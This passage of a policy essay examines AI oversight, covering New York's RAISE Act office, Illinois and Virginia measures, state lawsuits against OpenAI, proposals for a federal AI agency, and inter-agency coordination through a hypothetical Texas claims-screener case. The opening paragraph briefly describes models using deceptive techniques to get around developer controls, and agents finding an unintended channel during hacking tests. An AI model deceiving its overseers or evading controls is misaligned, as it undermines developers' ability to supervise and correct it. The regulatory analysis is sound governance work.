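The fourth kind is a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might not apply. But the company could argue that agents that found an unintended channel hadn't deceived anyone.

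DIGIT could probably settle the doubt with a rule. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the office consider additional reporting requirements. California's officials, by contrast, had to recommend that the legislature expand the state's reporting law.

New York's office is still small. It made its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman was previously head of compliance at an AI security company. Registration opened in November, and the office's first annual report isn't due until January 2028.

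Attorney General Letitia James announced her own team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, on November 17. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will also help enforce laws on AI-made intimate images, chatbot features for children and chatbots' responses to suicidal users. Its technical staff will support investigations by other parts of her office.

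This arrangement puts the evidence in one office and most of the power to punish in another. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that DIGIT may share its reports with the attorney general but doesn't have to. If DIGIT is slow to share them, the attorney general's unit may first learn about an incident from the press. The attorney general's office has one source of its own, a portal for whistleblowers at technology companies.

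A proposed follow-up to New York's RAISE Act would give regulators more authority over how companies develop models. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the proposal would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors and could limit how much computing power companies use. The current act has no comparable audit requirement.

### Illinois and Virginia

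Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, according to the governor's press release in Miller (2026), *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the summer of 2026. It takes effect in 2027, so nobody yet knows how much auditors will see. If they can read only what a company publishes, they will learn little that the public couldn't.

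In September, Pritzker created an AI Cabinet by executive order. It includes outside experts and leaders from the state's technology department, the police, emergency management, and the agencies that regulate finance, professions and utilities. It can make recommendations to all of these agencies, but each keeps its own powers. A group like this could notice when two agencies are worried about the same developer.

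The Illinois AI Cabinet will also study whether to make tax breaks and permits for data centers depend on AI safety. This could give a state some leverage over a developer that holds no license and sells nothing to the government. But a company can train its model somewhere else. Another idea is strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm its AI caused even if nobody could prove it had been careless.

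Virginia has firmer plans for data centers than for AI models. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22* (2026) creates a rapid-response AI task force, supported by a policy planning unit. It also sets five standards for data center companies, covering community consultation, the environment, electricity costs, clean energy and jobs, and makes the Office of the Chief Energy Officer responsible for coordinating the work. None of the standards concerns the safety of the models that the data centers run, so a developer could meet all five and still lose control of a model.

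### What lawsuits can do

State attorneys general can sue AI companies without waiting for a new office. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, which a medical board would struggle to act on.

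California's suit, filed in November, more directly concerns frontier safety. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models, so an inquiry may affect a developer well before any court rules.

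Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents that it would never publish, and a settlement can include promises about future products.

But a lawsuit is a poor way to prevent an accident. California sued about four months after the attack, and the case could last for years. OpenAI may release several new models in that time. A judge can decide whether the company broke the law but won't have staff to test its next model. Fines also mean little after a disaster that kills thousands of people.

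SB 53 and the RAISE Act reduce this problem by giving attorneys general rules to enforce before anyone gets hurt. New York, for example, can sue a large developer that ignores its own safety framework. The attorney general still has to learn of the violation through DIGIT, whistleblowers or the company's own reports. Companies also write their own frameworks, and a vague framework is harder to break.

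### The case for a new agency

In the 2023 Brookings commentary *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, argued for a specialist federal agency. The agency would cover the big online platforms as well as AI companies, and pay its experts properly. Wheeler agreed with Lina Khan that existing laws apply to AI, but pointed out that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914. He also argued that separate decisions by the FTC, the FCC and other regulators don't add up to a national policy.

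The agency Wheeler proposed would identify a risk, bring together industry experts and its own staff to write a code of conduct, and penalize companies that broke it. He thought codes could change faster than traditional regulations. But companies would help write the rules they had to follow, so the agency would need enough expertise to reject a weak draft.

*Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a 2023 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), compares three options for where to place a federal AI authority. SCSP is a US think tank that works on technology and national security. The last column of the table adds the nearest existing example of each option.

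| Option | Main advantages | Main drawbacks | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A new agency** | Builds up expertise and a view across all fields; can adapt quickly | Expensive and slow to set up; may struggle to hire; could draw work away from expert regulators | Spain's AI agency |
| **An office in an existing agency** | Uses the agency's staff and legal powers; costs less | The agency's older mission may narrow its view; limited power where other regulators are in charge | New York's DIGIT |
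| **A White House unit** | Neutral ground for bringing regulators together | Can't regulate directly; little influence over independent agencies | The Office of the National Cyber Director |

Cybersecurity has already shown the weakness of the White House option, since the cyber director's office couldn't get regulators to match their rules.

SCSP also looked at staffing. A permanent staff would have fewer conflicts of interest but cost more than outside contractors or experts on loan from companies. These outsiders would be more up to date, but developers might hesitate to show their secrets to someone who could soon work for a competitor. California's verification organizations could face the same problem.

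The cost of a federal agency is hard to estimate, but the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, gives some idea. It would authorize $100 million a year for the federal AI testing center, ten times the center's current budget. That is a small sum for the federal government and for the companies, so a fee on developers, like New York's, could cover it. Finding enough specialists is probably harder than funding the agency.

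Delay is a stronger objection to a new federal agency. New York put its office inside a department that already had lawyers, examiners and a building, and the office still took nine months after the governor first signed the law to make its first full-time hire. A new federal agency would start with none of these, and only after Congress passed a law to create it. Existing regulators and attorneys general would have to oversee the companies for years in the meantime. That is a reason to start with an office in an existing agency. Legislators could make the office independent later.

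The objection about unclear boundaries depends on what the agency covers. An agency for all AI would overlap with every domain regulator, because insurers, hospitals and carmakers all use AI. SCSP's own memo starts from the view that government should regulate AI by sector and outcome. An agency that covered only the building of frontier models would overlap much less, and the computing threshold gives it a fairly clear limit. But the threshold is crude, because it would exclude a dangerous model trained with less computing power, and legislators would have to adjust it as training became more efficient.

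Some overlap would still remain. Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot on a frontier model, and the chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The health regulator can examine the hospital's choices, such as whether a nurse reviewed the answers. The frontier agency may know from the developer's tests that the model often makes this mistake. If the two regulators don't share what they know, the hospital and the developer can blame each other. New York's act explicitly leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible.

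A frontier agency also wouldn't deal with most everyday harms. The RAISE Act's office will look for catastrophes, so it would have no particular reason to act when a chatbot gives one person bad advice about her blood pressure pills. Domain regulators and attorneys general would still have to handle those cases.

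## How can a central office and domain regulators share the work?

A state's central IT office and its domain regulators often each hold only part of the evidence about an AI system, just as a health regulator and a frontier AI agency could each hold half of the evidence about a dangerous chatbot. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, a central body (the hub) sets common rules and supplies specialists, and domain regulators and state agencies (the spokes) apply those rules. Ireland's planned AI office and New South Wales's Office for AI both resemble hubs.

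In a US state, the hub would probably be the central IT office. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the inventory** | The central office, with regulators adding systems they find at licensed firms | One list shows when the same product turns up in several fields |
| **Write the minimum standard** | The central office drafts it, and each regulator adopts it under its own law | The central office can't bind private firms |
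| **Test systems** | Central specialists and the regulator's field experts, together | Each group finds faults that the other would miss |
| **Decide individual cases** | The regulator with power over the firm, or the agency that runs the program | Only that office can order a change |
| **Hear complaints** | Whichever office the person contacts, which enters the complaint in a shared record | Few people know which office is responsible |
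| **Settle disputes** | An official or panel above both sides, named in a statute | The central office would otherwise judge its own arguments |

A regulator that adopts the minimum standard can add to it but shouldn't weaken it. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes a similar arrangement for civil rights in the US. The Justice Department wrote model rules, other agencies adapted them slightly to their own programs, and a Justice Department office checked that the results were consistent.

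Connecticut has part of this arrangement. According to Connecticut's *AI Board and Governance* page, the state's CIO and chief data officer have chaired an AI board since spring 2024, and a subcommittee reviews agencies' high-risk proposals. The subcommittee only makes recommendations, and it covers only the state's own AI, so it doesn't review a private insurer's software.

### Tools that join agencies

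Freeman and Rossi studied how federal agencies work together when Congress gives several of them related powers. Some of their main examples come from the Obama administration, where Freeman worked on energy and climate policy, so she isn't a neutral judge of those examples.

Consultation is the simplest tool, and it can be weak or strong. Some laws only allow one agency to ask another's opinion, while others require it. US pesticide law also requires the EPA to respond to the two departments it must consult on draft rules. If they comment within 30 days, it must publish their comments with its reply. A federal regulator that licenses hydroelectric dams must follow other agencies' recommendations unless they conflict with its legal duties. In one of the strongest forms, the Interior Department can't issue rules on coal mining waste without the EPA's consent. California has one of the weaker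 forms, which requires departments to consult the Department of Technology before awarding an AI contract.

Weak consultation fails when officials treat it as a formality or ask too late. For example, the offshore drilling regulator had apparently already made its decisions about the Gulf of Mexico when the federal ocean agency raised environmental concerns. Strong consultation can cause delay, because the agency whose consent is needed can hold out. Requiring two offices to approve a vendor's product means the vendor has to satisfy both, but requiring both to approve a new rule for vendors lets the industry block the rule by persuading one of them to refuse.

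Agencies can also sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that divides up tasks or sets terms for sharing information. These agreements are quick to make and easy to change, but courts generally can't enforce them. In 2006 nine federal agencies signed one to speed up permits for power lines on federal land, with the Energy Department as coordinator. It had little effect, and applicants still went from agency to agency. A new agreement in 2009 named different lead agencies, set deadlines and required a single shared record. More agreements don't necessarily help. Food safety had 71 of them and oversight was still fragmented, according to a 2010 newspaper report that Freeman and Rossi cite.

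A joint rule is harder to ignore, because it binds the agencies and the firms. In 2009 carmakers faced fuel economy standards from the auto safety regulator, NHTSA, and separate greenhouse gas standards from the EPA and California. NHTSA and the EPA wrote their standards together. Their technical staff pooled data and checked each other's cost estimates. Each agency kept its own model, but NHTSA revised its model after seeing the EPA's research.

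Joint rules take a lot of staff time, which may be why they made up only 3.9 percent of federal rules in 2010. They are also hard to change, which is a drawback when regulating AI. A state IT office usually couldn't co-issue a rule that binds private firms, but it could lend its data scientists to an insurance department and a medical board that were writing one together.

Shared specialist staff would help with all these tools. Freeman and Rossi recommend joint teams that start work before either agency has settled on an answer, with the agency required to consult paying part of the cost. Without a budget, the arrangement depends on goodwill, and the lending office may recall its people when it gets busy. Colleagues who work closely together may also become reluctant to criticize each other, though Freeman and Rossi think this is unlikely because each agency would share responsibility for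 a bad result.

### Why let two offices check the same system?

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that some overlap between agencies makes government more reliable, though most reformers try to remove it. He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system with enough spare parts can be more reliable than any of its parts. Each spare adds a similar cost but multiplies the reduction in risk, according to passages quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about military purchasing.

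Landau also thought that overlap helps an organization notice its mistakes. He wrote that with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). The bank examiner study is a good example because it needed two sets of ratings to detect any leniency.

Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing overlap with coordination. Two agencies can have the same job without ever speaking to each other, and agencies with different jobs can still meet every week.

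Suppose a central IT office and an insurance department both review the same 100 faulty AI systems. The IT office misses 30 percent and the insurance department misses 40 percent. If their errors are independent, the insurance department also misses 40 percent of the 30 systems that the IT office missed, so only 12 get past both.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose both offices rely on the vendor's documents, which hide the fault in 20 of the 100 systems, so neither office can find those 20. Of the other 80, the IT office misses 10 and the insurance department misses 20, so their individual error rates are still 30 and 40 percent. If their errors on those 80 are independent, both miss an average of 2.5 (one-eighth × one-quarter × 80). Including the hidden 20, both miss 22.5 faulty systems, almost twice as many as before.

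The offices may also put in less effort when they share a task. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses game theory to model a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task, when each agency chooses how hard to work. Several agencies can do worse than one because each may leave the work to the others. Redundancy is most useful when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's, and less useful if even one agency largely shares them.

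| Of 100 faulty systems | IT office misses | Insurance department misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors are independent** | 30 | 40 | 12 |
| **Vendor documents hide 20 faults from both** | 30 | 40 | 22.5 |
| **Each office relaxes because the other is checking** | 50 | 60 | 30 |

In the last row, two careless reviewers do no better than the IT office working alone with its usual care. If they were a little less careful, adding the second reviewer would make things worse.

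Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each office independently objects to 10 percent of sound systems and either can block one, together they hold up 19 percent. A state should therefore reserve double review for systems that could do serious harm, and have the two reviewers use different evidence. The IT office could run its own tests on the software while the insurance department examined past decisions and appeals. Withholding each office's result from the other until both had finished would prevent copying.

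### The two copies of the claims screener

The Texas claims-screening model, which one vendor sold to both a private health insurer and the state's Medicaid agency, shows how a central office and domain regulators might share the work. The case is hypothetical because Texas doesn't have the full arrangement.

Suppose the model learned from commercial claims, in which clinics usually record a patient's progress in a separate field. Clinics that treat mostly Medicaid patients often record it in the doctor's notes instead. The model treats an empty field as a sign that treatment isn't working, so it suggests denying further physical therapy to people recovering from strokes. Busy clinicians accept most of its suggestions.

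Over three months, the Medicaid agency denies 300 of these requests. Forty patients appeal and 30 win. The insurer denies 60, and six of the eight patients who appeal win. The insurance department might not notice six reversals, and the Medicaid agency might blame its 30 on sloppy paperwork by the clinics. The shared record sorts complaints and appeals by product, so an analyst at the central IT office can see that patients won 36 of 48 appeals involving the same model and the same treatment.

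The central office sends a data scientist to work with a doctor from the insurance department and a Medicaid clinician. They run 200 past requests through the model twice, the second time with only one change: the progress score is moved from the notes into the form. The model now suggests approval in 45 cases that it had marked for denial. The reviewers didn't need the vendor's documents to get this result, and the vendor can't easily dispute it.

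The insurance commissioner orders the insurer to stop using the suggestions and review all 60 denials again. This is fairly easy in Texas, where software may not deny care, even in part. The commissioner can't give the Medicaid agency the same order, so the agency's director has to switch off the suggestions and reopen the 300 cases. The attorney general could pursue the vendor if it has broken the state's AI rules, but the required warnings would slow the case. The central office adds the empty-field test to its minimum standard and warns other agencies that use the product.

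Reopening the cases matters because 312 of the 360 patients never appealed. A fix that applied only to new requests would leave them without the therapy.

The case could still get lost at several points:

- The insurer may list the software under its own name for it, so the shared record doesn't connect the two copies. A common product number would help.
- Texas keeps both offices' findings confidential and doesn't require them to share. A written agreement can set the terms of sharing, as a 2005 agreement between two federal regulators did for data on energy trading, but it can't override a statute. The legislature may have to permit the exchange.
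- The Medicaid agency may dispute the test and keep using the model. The dispute then needs a deadline and someone with the power to decide it, or the denials will continue while the offices argue.
- A large employer that pays its own workers' medical bills may use a third copy. The commissioner's power over such plans is uncertain and the central office has none, so the state may be able to do little more than notify the federal Labor Department.

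### Does sharing the work let everyone avoid blame?

If a newspaper reported the therapy denials, the insurance commissioner could point to the central office's minimum standard, the central office could reply that it only gives advice, and the Medicaid agency could say that it relied on both. Freeman and Rossi acknowledge that agencies that share responsibility may do less and blame each other for failures. Shah (2019) also warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring agencies to coordinate may blur who in the executive branch is accountable. SCSP saw a risk that a new AI office paired with existing regulators would be cumbersome or merely rubber-stamp their decisions.

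The best reply to this serious objection is to share information and testing but leave each decision to one named official. The commissioner decides what the insurer must do, and the Medicaid director what the agency must do. An official who rejects the test team's findings should have to publish the reasons within, say, 30 days, leaving out patients' details. Journalists and legislators would then know whom to question. Freeman and Rossi also argue that agencies with formal commitments to each other can monitor each other, which adds to Congress's oversight, although this argument is based more on reasoning than on measured results.

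Giving one official sole responsibility doesn't guarantee action either. The director of OPM, the federal personnel agency, had the authority to shut down its insecure systems but left them running, and hackers later stole data from them. Naming a coordinator isn't enough, as the failed power line agreement showed. The named official also needs a deadline and someone outside the agency to check the result. CISA's directives to federal agencies included both.

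The objection is strongest when several offices must agree on a single decision, because each can say it would have acted differently alone. Britain tried a similar arrangement for AI advice.

### Britain's joint advice service

In April 2024 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators covering competition, communications, data protection and finance, opened a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. A company could ask for free, informal advice on a new product that raised questions for at least two of the regulators. One regulator led each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve it. A board made up of directors from the four regulators met every two weeks to settle problems.

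The DRCF hired the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, a consultancy, to evaluate the pilot and summarized its findings in *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). The hub received 30 applications. It gave nine companies full answers and partly helped another 11. Companies said they understood the rules better and had saved time and money, and one decided to make the UK a priority market. The evaluators praised how the regulators ran the project together.

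The service was slow, however. The target was eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. Companies sometimes needed help to work out what to ask, and regulators were still developing some of the relevant policies. The regulators also had different approval procedures and disagreed about how much risk to take in giving advice. Sharing drafts earlier helped, but the DRCF acknowledged that its answers were not yet fully cohesive.

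The pilot cost about £1.27 million, or roughly £63,000 for each company helped. That figure slightly overstates the cost of helping each one, because the total includes setup and advertising, and other companies could learn from the eight case studies the service published. Even so, a state should be cautious about expecting a hub to save money.

The pilot tested only advice. Nobody had to order a company to stop using a faulty system or decide who was to blame for one, and no central IT office took part. A company asking for advice also has good reason to cooperate, while an insurer under investigation may not. If four willing regulators needed more than 13 weeks to agree on informal advice, a state shouldn't make an urgent order wait for every office to sign it.

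The evaluators recommended keeping the service and expanding it modestly. They suggested sorting questions by topic, separating simple questions from complex ones, and running short joint projects on particular subjects. The regulators planned a new hub that would begin with questions about agentic AI, according to Hersey's *UK plans improved hub for AI regulation advice following pilot* (2025).
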